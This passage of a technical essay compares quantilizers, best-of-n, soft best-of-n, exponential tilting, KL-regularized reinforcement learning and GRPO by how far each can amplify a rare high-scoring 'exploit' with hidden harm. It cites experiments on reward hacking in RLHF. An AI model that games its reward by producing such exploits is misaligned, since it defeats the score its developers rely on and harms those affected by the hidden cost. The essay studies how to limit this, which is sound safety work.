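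An exact target can also be safer. In the running example, asking for a score of exactly 1 returns only the good output, while asking for at least 1 returns the exploit once in 100,000 draws. An exact target helps only when the worst outputs score well above it, which a designer would have to know in advance.

Some systems condition on a range of scores instead of an exact score. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) divides the scores into K bins, gives each bin its own token, and prompts a dialogue model with the token for the top bin. This is threshold conditioning, with the lower edge of the top bin as the threshold. If the bins hold equal numbers of examples, the model approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/K. If the bins cover equal ranges of score, q is whatever fraction of the examples falls in the top bin. When the score is pass or fail, the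 model trains with one token for each result, and the user prompts it with the pass token.

A program can also condition on a score of at least t using a model that accepts only exact target scores. It samples a target from the recorded scores that meet the threshold, in proportion to how often each occurs, and prompts the model with it. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes the same two steps with exponential weights instead of a cutoff.

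With prompting, stronger selection takes no extra time. The model responds equally fast whether half of its training runs reached the requested score or only one in a million did. It will even respond to a request for a score that no run reached, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training does not constrain its behaviour in that case.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs neither a threshold nor labelled training data. For an output x, let F(x) be the base probability of scoring no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability of scoring strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than x with probability F(x)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(x)ⁿ. If no two outputs tie, the probability that x wins is the difference between these, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show:

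π(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

When each output is rare, as with long texts, this gives a density ratio of about n × uⁿ⁻¹ for an output that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution. The ratio approaches n for the highest-scoring outputs and decreases smoothly as the score falls, whereas a quantilizer's ratio drops abruptly to zero at its threshold.

| Share of base outputs that x outscores | Density ratio, 0.1-quantilizer | Density ratio, best-of-10 |
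|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.3 |
| 91% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.1 |
| Nearly 100% | 10 | 10 |

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Under best-of-n, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, as given earlier. For n = 10 that is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for the 0.1-quantilizer. The largest density ratio is 10 for both, so the harm under either is guaranteed to be at most ten times the base harm.

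Under that guarantee, the quantilizer's output beats a random draw from the base distribution 95% of the time, compared with 10/11, or 91%, for best-of-10. Best-of-19 matches the quantilizer's 95%. Its KL divergence is only 2.00 nats, which is lower than the quantilizer's, but its largest density ratio is 19, so it could do nearly twice as much harm.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so it is negligible when n is moderate and every output is very rare. The running example is far from that case. The true divergence of best-of-10 there is 0.89 nats, while the formula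 gives 1.40. Best-of-10 returns the good output 65% of the time, with an expected hidden cost of 10. The 0.1-quantilizer returns it almost every time at the same expected hidden cost.

Theorists disagree about how good best-of-n is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge methods by expected true reward. They find that best-of-n is optimal only if n is well chosen and the policy it is compared with has a bounded density ratio everywhere, and that a large n hurts performance when the score is wrong. Sriraman and Block judge methods by win rate, the share of comparisons a method wins against the base distribution, and find that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

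Win rate is a poor measure where hidden harms matter, because a catastrophe counts as only one lost comparison. In the running example, the exploit lowers the win rate of best-of-10 by at most 0.001 percentage points, although it causes all 10 units of expected harm, which expected reward would include in full.

Sriraman and Block find that best-of-n gets worse, even by their own measure, if n is too large, because the number of draws also sets the strength of selection. To control these separately, they use the sampled version of a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best N/M of N draws (rounded up), so extra draws don't strengthen the selection beyond M. Its win rate according to the score is at most 1/N below the exact quantilizer's. They also state that the total variation distance between the two (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most 1/N,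 which can't be right in general. With N = M = 10, the procedure is plain best-of-10, and 35% of its results come from outside the top tenth, which the exact quantilizer never samples.

### Softening the cut-off

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) modifies best-of-n by choosing randomly among the n draws, with probability proportional to exp(R/β), instead of always choosing the one with the highest score R. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a plain draw from the base distribution. With β fixed, it approaches exponential tilting as n increases. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the sampled one is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.2 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.04 nats. Halving β to 0.1 makes the bound 150 times larger, so keeping it at 0.04 nats takes about 150,000 draws.

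*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the limit of this growth. A more general form of the bound is ln(1 + c/n), where c depends on how unevenly the exponential weights are spread. As β approaches zero, c + 1 approaches one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring outputs. In the running example that is a million, which is also the number of draws rejection sampling would need to find the exploit. With fewer draws, soft best-of-n may approximate strong tilting poorly, but it is safer because it returns one of n draws, so its density ratio can't exceed n at any temperature.

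The threshold itself can be softened in a similar way. *Scalable Soft Optimization* replaces the pass-or-fail test with a smooth S-shaped function of the score,

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x) − t)/α)),

where a smaller α makes the step sharper. A sampler can use s(x) as the probability of accepting x. If it accepts a fraction a of all draws, the density ratio of x is s(x)/a, which is at most 1/a, so the acceptance rate takes over the role of the pass rate in the cost bound. As α approaches zero, the hard threshold returns. If t instead rises far above every available score, s(x) becomes proportional to exp(R(x)/α), and the result approaches exponential tilting with temperature α. The acceptance rate then falls towards zero, and 1/a stops being a useful limit.

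## Exponential tilting and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Developers rarely apply the weights exp(R/β) directly. They more often use KL-regularized reinforcement learning, whose exact optimum is the tilted distribution. If tilting fails to protect against some hidden harm, so does the policy that the training aims for.

### From the penalty to the tilt

Let π* be the tilted distribution, p(x) exp(R(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

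R(x) = β ln[π*(x)/p(x)] + β ln Z.

Substituting this for the score turns the objective, for any policy π, into

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖p) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*),

because the terms in ln p(x) cancel. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (Since ln u ≤ u − 1, the sum Σ π(x) ln[π*(x)/π(x)], which is −KL(π‖π*), is at most Σ π*(x) − Σ π(x) = 0.) So π* is the only maximum, and the objective there equals β ln Z.

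*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several other standard results from the same fact, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered a formula already known in physics and control theory. The proof requires Z to be finite, which is guaranteed if the score has an upper limit.

Z is the base distribution's average of exp(R/β). The density ratio of π* to the base distribution is exp(R(x)/β)/Z, so an output becomes more likely only when its score is above β ln Z. A single output with a very high score can raise Z enough to make every other output less likely, including those with above-average scores. Adding a constant to every score changes Z but not π*. For a language model, Z depends on the prompt, and *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes it as intractable because it sums over every possible answer.

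The weights depend only on R/β, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. When β is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and π* is close to p. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the base distribution conditioned on the highest available score, with tied outputs in their original proportions. For intermediate β, an output that is ten times rarer than another under p must score β ln 10, or about 2.3β, points higher to be equally likely under π*. In the running example, the exploit is 100,000 times rarer than the good output under p and scores 19 points more, so it becomes the more likely of the two under π* once β falls below about 1.65.

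### The tilt as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base distribution as the prior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimality", whose probability given the output x is exp(R(x)/β). Updating on O = 1 gives

p(x | O = 1) = p(x) exp(R(x)/β)/Z.

In their illustration, the score R is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(R) is that probability, Z is the chance that a random text from the base model is inoffensive, and the posterior is the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness. The training objective, divided by β, is a lower bound on ln Z, and by the identity above, the gap is exactly KL(π‖π*). Maximizing such a bound to approximate a posterior is called variational inference.

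On this view, the problem is one of inference only because of the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy collapses onto a few top-scoring outputs, as described earlier. Korbak and colleagues argue that better exploration would not prevent this, since a learner that sampled every possible text evenly would still reach the same optimum. They also point to methods outside reinforcement learning that match a target distribution and perform about as well, and conclude that the matching explains the performance. Their framing separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, so filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning its weights can both approximate the same posterior.

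Collapse is not always a fault, though. Someone who asks for a summary may want only the best one, and the score could reward variety when someone wants ten different answers. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, but reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor. They also admit that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence holds in the limit and only suggests what training does in practice.

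More important for hidden harm, Bayes' rule doesn't limit how far a posterior can move from the prior. If the likelihood favours the exploit strongly enough, the posterior will too, however small the exploit's prior probability, so it matters where the likelihood comes from.

### What the likelihood means

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, admits that defining optimality through exp(reward) may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and justifies it by the natural posterior that follows. (Levine's setting is a sequence of actions, and where chance affects the outcome, tilting whole trajectories also favours lucky ones, so it differs from reinforcement learning.)

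The quantity exp(R/β) can be a probability only if the score is never positive, which Korbak and colleagues assume in their proof. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions the alternative of treating it as a weighting factor. This removes the restriction, but then there is no event for the model to condition on.

If the score has a maximum, R_max, subtracting it from every score keeps the exponential at or below 1, so it can be used as a probability, and leaves the tilt unchanged. Rejection sampling could then draw from π* exactly by accepting each output with probability exp((R(x) − R_max)/β). In the running example at β = 2, it would always accept the exploit but would accept the good output only about once in 13,000 tries and an ordinary one about once in 22,000. Here "optimal" means little more than "as good as the exploit". The overall acceptance rate is about one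 in 20,000, so the exploit's density ratio, which is the reciprocal of that rate, is about 20,000.

The shape of the likelihood is also arbitrary, because tilting depends on the gaps between scores, and those gaps often reflect incidental choices in how the scoring model was built. Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking of outputs, so stretching the top scores doesn't affect them.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) removes some of this freedom by defining a good answer as one that would beat a chosen reference answer. Conditioning on goodness then requires the score ln P(good | x). The paper's reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so the difference between two answers' raw scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another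 99.9%. At β = 1, tilting by the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. With the logarithmic score, the factor is about 1.01.

With this score, tilting at β = 1 conditions on one favourable verdict, and tilting at β = 1/2 weights each output by P(good | x)², as if two independent judges had to approve it. The transformation also limits how much the exploit can gain in the running example. If the example's scores are log-odds and the good output is the reference, the probability of being good is 0.27 for the ordinary output, 0.5 for the good output and almost 1 for the exploit. This probability averages 0.29 under the base distribution, so at β = 1 no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/0.29, or about 3.4.

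The likelihood can also come from the generator itself. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) use the model's own log-probability as the score, which gives a tilted distribution proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, the probability of the exploit falls to about one in 800 billion, because this score favours outputs that are already common. It also suppresses rare, excellent outputs, and Tomihari and Sato find that the gain in true reward depends on how well true reward correlates with the model's own probabilities.

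### The missing cap

With the original scores, tilting behaves very differently. As before, the expected hidden cost equals the exploit's density ratio.

| β | Good output's probability | Exploit's probability | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0007% | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.005% | 0.12 | 0.002 | 53 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 20,000 |
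| 1.5 | 11.4% | 36% | 7.3 | 4.3 | 361,000 |
| 1 | 0.06% | 99.8% | 20 | 13.8 | 998,000 |

At β = 2, the tilted distribution is only 0.20 nats from the base distribution, compared with 2.3 nats for the 0.1-quantilizer, but its expected hidden cost is about 2,000 times the quantilizer's. Because KL divergence is an average of logarithms, making the exploit 20,000 times as likely adds only about 2% × ln 20,000, or 0.20 nats. At β = 2, this is a penalty of 0.4, which is about as much as the exploit adds to the mean score.

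No value of β gives a good compromise. The good output's probability peaks at about 15%, far below its probability under the 0.1-quantilizer. As β falls further, probability shifts from the good output to the exploit.

Choosing β therefore doesn't set a cap on the density ratio, though a weaker limit holds. Tilting can make an output that scores r at most 1/P(R ≥ r) times as likely, because outputs scoring at least r contribute at least P(R ≥ r) exp(r/β) to Z. A threshold at r would raise that output's probability by exactly this factor, so tilting never favours the output more than the threshold would. For the exploit, the limit is a million, and it grows without bound for rarer and higher-scoring outputs.

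A bounded score solves the problem in principle. If scores lie between R_min and R_max, Z is at least exp(R_min/β), so the density ratio is at most

exp((R_max − R_min)/β).

Suppose a designer clips the running example's scores at 2, so the exploit scores 2 instead of 20. At β = 1, the limit is e², or about 7.4, and the exploit's actual probability is about 6 in a million, down from 99.8%. The good output's probability rises to 23%.

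The clip's effectiveness depends on β. With the same clip and β = 0.1, the limit is about 485 million, and the exploit's probability is back up to 18%. Clipping at 1 is much safer because, in this example, it keeps the exploit's probability at or below one in 100,000 at any β, as the quantilizer does. But to clip there, a designer must know roughly where real quality ends and exploits begin.

Experiments support some, but not all, ways of bounding the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model against a learned reward and had a stronger model compare its answers with those of the starting model. Lower fixed ceilings on the reward and a stronger KL penalty both reduced reward hacking. On one benchmark, the model trained on the raw reward won only 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for answer length. Applying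 an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0 and 1 raised this to 71%.

Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave a win rate of 0%, possibly because the running mean rises as the policy improves its score, which raises the ceiling too. The logarithmic score of Wang and colleagues had a win rate of 48%, slightly worse than the starting model, although they found that it beat raw scores at every penalty strength they tried. The logarithmic score has an upper limit but no lower limit, which may affect the stability of training.

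Huang and colleagues change the penalty instead of the score. They penalize the χ² divergence, which grows with the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. If the penalty is β/2 times the average density ratio, the optimal ratio is (R(x) − λ)/β, or zero where this is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio therefore grows linearly with the score wherever it is positive. At β = 2, the exploit becomes about 11 times as likely, compared with 20,000 times under the KL penalty.

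### Pass or fail

The three methods meet when the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let q be the base distribution's pass rate. Then Z = 1 − q + q exp(1/β), and tilting raises the pass rate to

s = q exp(1/β)/Z.

All passing outputs get the same weight, as do all failing ones, so the result is a mixture:

π*(x) = s p(x | pass) + (1 − s) p(x | fail).

A passing output's density ratio is s/q, which is at most 1/q, and a failing output's is below 1. So the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base cost at every temperature. As β approaches zero, s approaches 1, and the tilt becomes conditioning on a pass, which is equivalent to a quantilizer whose fraction is the pass rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this limit and shows that the conditioned distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base of all distributions that always pass.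 In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train a model directly towards this distribution without using a temperature.

Dymetman also recommends choosing the pass rate s instead of β, since the same β gives different pass rates for different models. To reach a 90% pass rate, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23 and one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45.

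One safety advantage of fixing β is that the density ratio can't exceed exp(1/β), however hard the task, because Z is at least 1. At β = 1 this bound is about 2.7, so the tilted distribution nearly always fails a task with a one-in-a-million pass rate, as a quantilizer with a fixed fraction would. But β is often much smaller in practice. At β = 0.04 the bound is about 72 billion, and the tilted distribution passes the same task more than 99.99% of the time, with a density ratio of almost a million.

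Pass/fail scores are common because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

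Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a simplified GRPO with an exact KL penalty and perfect optimization in each round. Every round produces a tilted version of the original base distribution, but with a reward gap between a pass and a fail of about 1/√(s(1 − s)) instead of 1, where s is the current pass rate. The gap is 2 when half the answers pass and about 10 when one in a hundred does. The rescaling therefore makes selection strongest where success is rare, which removes the protection that a fixed β gives on hard tasks.

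Mroueh proves that any pass rate at which this process settles is higher than the base rate. With q = 0.1 and β = 1, the pass rate given by the formula is 76% after the first round and then settles at about 45%, while an ordinary tilt would reach 23%. In Mroueh's experiment, a small model's success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Questions it had never solved hardly improved; tilting can't raise a pass rate that starts at zero.

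*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, at a stable policy, GRPO's actual penalty acts like KL(p‖π), the reverse of the ordinary KL penalty, and that the result is not an exponential tilt. For large groups, their analysis implies that the final pass rate satisfies s = q + √(s(1 − s))/β. Even as q approaches zero, s stays above 1/(1 + β²), which is one half at β = 1. Vojnovic and Yun find that using the ordinary KL penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation would restore the tilt.

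The table compares the optimal policies on the easy and hard tasks from the previous section, where the base pass rates are one half and one in a million.

| Method | Easy task: pass rate | Easy task: density ratio of a pass | Hard task: pass rate | Hard task: density ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a pass | 100% | 2 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 73% | 1.5 | 0.0003% | 2.7 |
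| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 100% | 2 | 99.999% | 1,000,000 |
| GRPO's own penalty, β = 1 | 85% | 1.7 | 50% | 500,000 |

All of these policies keep passing outputs in their base proportions, so none gives an output more than 1/q times its base probability. This limit depends on the KL penalty as well as on the pass/fail score. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty, and every policy that always passes is then equally good. With a pass mark of 1 in the running example, the penalized optimum returns the exploit at most once in 100,000 draws. Without the penalty, a policy that returns only the exploit is also optimal.

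## Whether these methods are bounded optimization

Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a tool for "limited optimization", and economists and AI researchers have studied exponential tilting under the name of bounded rationality. Both names fit, since each rule gets the highest score possible within some limit. But the limits are different, and limiting how hard a method selects doesn't necessarily limit harm.

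### The limit behind each rule

A quantilizer has the highest mean score of any rule whose largest density ratio is 1/q. Tilting has the highest mean score of any rule with the same KL divergence or less. This follows from the identity in the previous section, which rearranges to

E_π[R] = β ln Z + β KL(π‖p) − β KL(π‖π*).

If a policy π is no further from the base distribution than the tilted distribution π* is, its middle term is no larger than that of π*, and its last term cannot raise its score.

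*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes an agent with limited resources for deliberation, which can move only a set number of bits away from its prior strategy. This limit determines the temperature, as *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) notes, so fixing the limit has a different effect from fixing β. On the earlier hard task, where one base output in a million passes, β = 1 makes passing outputs only 2.7 times as likely. A limit of 2.3 nats lets β fall until about 20% of outputs pass, which makes each passing output about 200,000 times as likely.

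The same problem can be turned around. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) points out that maximizing utility under a KL limit is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence for a required level of performance. Threshold conditioning meets a stricter requirement, that every output must pass. If π returns only passing outputs and q is the base pass rate, then

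KL(π‖p) = ln(1/q) + KL(π‖p(·|pass)),

and the last term is zero only for the conditioned distribution. That distribution also has the lowest possible maximum density ratio, because a policy that squeezes all its probability into a fraction q of the base must make something at least 1/q times as likely. When success has to be certain, it therefore makes no difference which of the two quantities the designer wants to keep small.

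| Rule | Limit or requirement | What the rule achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing | A cap on the largest density ratio | Highest mean score |
| Huang and colleagues' χ² penalty | A cap on the average density ratio | Highest mean score |
| Exponential tilting | A cap on the average logarithm of the density ratio (KL) | Highest mean score |
| Threshold conditioning | Every output must pass | Smallest KL divergence and smallest maximum density ratio |

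When outputs can score higher or lower instead of just passing, the choice of limit strongly affects the result. In the running example, the 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a mean score of 1.0. Tilting with the same KL divergence (β of about 1.6) has a mean score of 4.2, but most of that score comes from the exploit, which it returns 20% of the time. Its expected hidden cost is about 202,000, compared with 10 for the quantilizer.

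If both rules instead have to keep every density ratio at or below 10, tilting needs a β of about 8.6 and returns the good output only 11% of the time, whereas the quantilizer returns it almost always. Clipping the exploit's score at 2 raises tilting's rate to 28%. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a bounded score always puts some cap on tilting's density ratios. However, only the top-scoring outputs get near the cap, so tilting leaves much of what it allows unused.

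The gap is modest when the base scores follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is σ, the largest possible gain in mean score for a KL budget K is σ√(2K), which is 2.15σ at 2.30 nats. The 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.75σ. The square-root formula may also help explain a result from training with human feedback. Bai and colleagues found that mean reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and Korbak and colleagues list this among the results their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain. A policy that made the best use of its KL budget would show the same pattern if scores were roughly bell-shaped.

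### Two guarantees at the same KL divergence

The running example could be unusually unkind to tilting, so it's worth working out what a KL budget permits in general. Take any event with base probability ε, and let y be its probability after selection. The cheapest way to get from ε to y is to scale all the outputs inside the event by one factor and all those outside it by another, since uneven scaling only adds KL divergence. The divergence is then

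K(y) = y ln(y/ε) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − ε)].

This is zero at y = ε, rises steadily, and reaches ln(1/ε) when the event is certain, as *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also notes. For any smaller budget, y has exactly one highest value.

If ε is one in a million and the KL budget is 2.30 nats, the event's probability y can be at most 0.203. At that value, the first term is 0.203 × ln(203,000), or about 2.48, and the second is about −0.18, so they sum to the budget. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence can raise the event's probability to at most one in 100,000, so the KL budget alone permits a probability about 20,000 times higher.

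A rougher bound makes the reason clearer. The formula for K(y) is never less than y ln(1/ε) − ln 2, so

y ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

The event's rarity enters the bound only through its logarithm. Here the bound gives 21.7%, close to the exact answer. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) study the same quantity in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* to find how far a shift in the data could raise a classifier's error rate. For very rare events, the quantity is roughly K/ln(1/ε) under a KL limit and shrinks like the square root of ε under a χ² limit.

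The table gives the highest probability possible under each kind of limit. Each limit equals the 0.1-quantilizer's own value: a maximum density ratio of 10, a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

| Base probability of the event | Density ratio at most 10 | χ² at most 9 | KL at most 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 330 | 20% |
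| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,500 | 13% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 9.5% |

The quantilizer's limit, in the first column, is proportional to the accident's probability under the base distribution. If careful demonstrators make an accident a thousand times rarer, the limit also falls by a factor of a thousand. Under the KL limit, making the accident a billion times rarer lowers the permitted probability only from 43% to 9.5%. Cleaning up the base distribution is therefore a poor way to make a KL-regularized system safe.

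It also means that a KL budget does not limit expected harm to any fixed multiple of its value under the base distribution. Suppose all the harm comes from a single event with harm 1/ε, so that the base distribution's expected harm is 1. After selection, the expected harm can be y/ε, which is about 200,000 for the one-in-a-million event and 95 billion for the one-in-a-trillion event. It grows without limit as ε shrinks.

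Tilting reaches these limits when the score rewards exactly the event in question, because it then multiplies the probability of every output inside the event by one fixed factor and that of every output outside it by another. It comes very close in the running example, where 2.30 nats gives the exploit a probability of 20.2%, just under the maximum of 20.3%. If the score is unrelated to the event, tilting doesn't raise the event's probability. The KL figures are worst cases for events that the score favours, and an exploit is such an event.

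A small enough KL budget would work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, observes that reward hacking stays unlikely if the KL bound and the base policy's chance of hacking are both small. But the bound may have to be tiny. Keeping the one-in-a-million event at or below one in 100,000 requires a budget of about 0.000014 nats. With that budget, the probability of the good output in the running example could rise only from 10% to 10.16%, so the system would be safe but practically unchanged.

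Limiting the average density ratio is a reasonable compromise. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) clips the scores and penalizes this average, and proves that the average can't exceed 1 plus the range of the clipped scores divided by β. With a range of 18 and β = 2, the limit is 10, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's average. The probability of a one-in-a-million event could then rise to about 0.3%, which is 300 times what the quantilizer allows but about one-seventieth of what the KL budget allows.

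Total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, is a worse quantity to limit than KL divergence. The 0.1-quantilizer can be 0.9 from its base policy, and a limit of 0.9 would let an event go from impossible to 90% likely. A finite KL divergence at least keeps impossible events impossible, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives this as a reason to prefer it. The paper also shows that under a total variation limit, only the optimal actions gain probability, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

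### Optimization measured in bits

People often describe selection in bits. Drawing from the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so the top half takes one bit, the top tenth 3.3 and the top millionth 19.9. If nothing straddles a quantilizer's cut-off, this is the KL divergence measured in bits instead of nats. For the top tenth, 3.3 bits equals 2.30 nats.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues explain why the measure should be a logarithm. They imagine someone who draws points at random until one lands in a target set, which takes 1/P draws on average if the target has probability P. They want a measure of deliberation effort that varies continuously with P, is higher for rarer targets, and adds up over stages. Narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of what remains, should take as much effort as narrowing them to a hundredth in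 one go. Only a multiple of −log P meets these conditions. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) similarly interprets the inverse temperature as a measure of how many samples an agent draws before taking the best.

The quantilizer's guarantee is easy to restate in bits. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million takes 19.9 bits of selection to produce reliably. A quantilizer that applies 3.3 bits leaves at least 16.6 bits to chance, so it produces the exploit with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

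Tilting with a KL divergence of 3.3 bits has no such ceiling, because 3.3 bits is only the average log probability ratio between the tilted and base distributions. In the running example, the exploit's log ratio is 17.6 bits.

### An optimizer with a few bits of output

If selection is measured in bits, a quantilizer may essentially be a perfect optimizer with limited output. A November 2021 post by itaibn0, listed on GreaterWrong as *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as an optimizer that picks the best strategy it can write down in n bits. Either one may need a constant number of extra bits to match the other.

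The argument runs in both directions:

- Suppose the optimizer's best n-bit strategy is S. If the base distribution consists of random strategies, and a strategy that takes n bits to write turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws, then a quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ has to do at least as well as S.
- Suppose instead that the quantilizer picks from the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies. A pseudorandom generator can produce a fixed, numbered list of strategies that is a fair sample of them all. One of the first few times 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly be in that top fraction, and the optimizer can name it by giving its number, which takes about n bits.

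The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were not satisfied with that.

A commenter replied that a quantilizer's usefulness depends entirely on its base distribution. If a humanoid robot's base distribution is random motor commands, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, and q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over a model of these people would do better than they do. The commenter accepted that this is equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, but said that those bits serve as the random seed for an imitation of a human.

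The reply seems right, and best-of-n shows why. Suppose a superintelligence picks one of ten drafts by careful people, which takes 3.3 bits, and has no influence over what they write. Even if it wants the exploit, it can pick the exploit only when one of the ten drafts is the exploit, or about once in 100,000 tries. If the base distribution were random programs, the same 3.3 bits would be nearly useless. Raising the allowance to 20 bits would make the optimizer more useful, but it could also produce any harmful program that takes 20 bits to write.

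The unspecified constant also weakens the equivalence for safety purposes. Twenty extra bits are negligible when comparing strategies that are millions of bits long, but they multiply the harm permitted by the cost bound by about a million. Two systems can therefore be equivalent in the post's sense while only one has a useful guarantee. The post is persuasive about how well the two systems pursue a goal, but it barely addresses hidden cost.

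### Inference or optimization

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks regards exponential reweighting as much more like an optimizer than threshold selection is. Marks expects reweighting to overfit a frozen reward model in a similar way to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, because the two have the same target, and proposes testing whether a quantilizer overfits less. The equal-KL comparison supports Marks's view when a few outputs have extreme scores, but not when scores are pass or fail, because tilting's density ratio then never exceeds that of conditioning on a pass.

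Ortega and colleagues describe the same exponential rule in terms of satisficing, because rejection sampling accepts the first candidate that passes a random test of being good enough. The standard for this test is usually the highest attainable utility, which in the running example belongs to the exploit, although the description sounds much milder than Marks's.

Korbak and colleagues, who interpret the KL penalty in Bayesian terms, go furthest in rejecting the language of optimization. The online version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example of the collapse that the penalty prevents. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to produce text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could.

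Some readers of the post disagreed. One argued that the best action isn't random, so training should often aim for a policy with no randomness. This reader thought that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, and that staying close to text from the web is a stopgap. They still valued the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

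Another reader answered that people may never be able to give good feedback on a goal like telling the truth, in which case staying close to existing data is an important protection. This reader also wanted a model that predicts the world well, and saw the penalty as a way to extract a particular conditional distribution from it. Korbak's side attributed the disagreement to whether people want a language model to be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

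The case for inference is weaker for an agent that has to learn about its environment by acting in it. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that a popular way of casting reinforcement learning as inference ignores how an agent's actions affect what it later observes, and so misses the value of exploring. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* adds that earlier approximations can be arbitrarily poor and don't carry out genuine statistical inference. Neither objection affects the formula for a single text with a known score, where the tilted distribution is the posterior.

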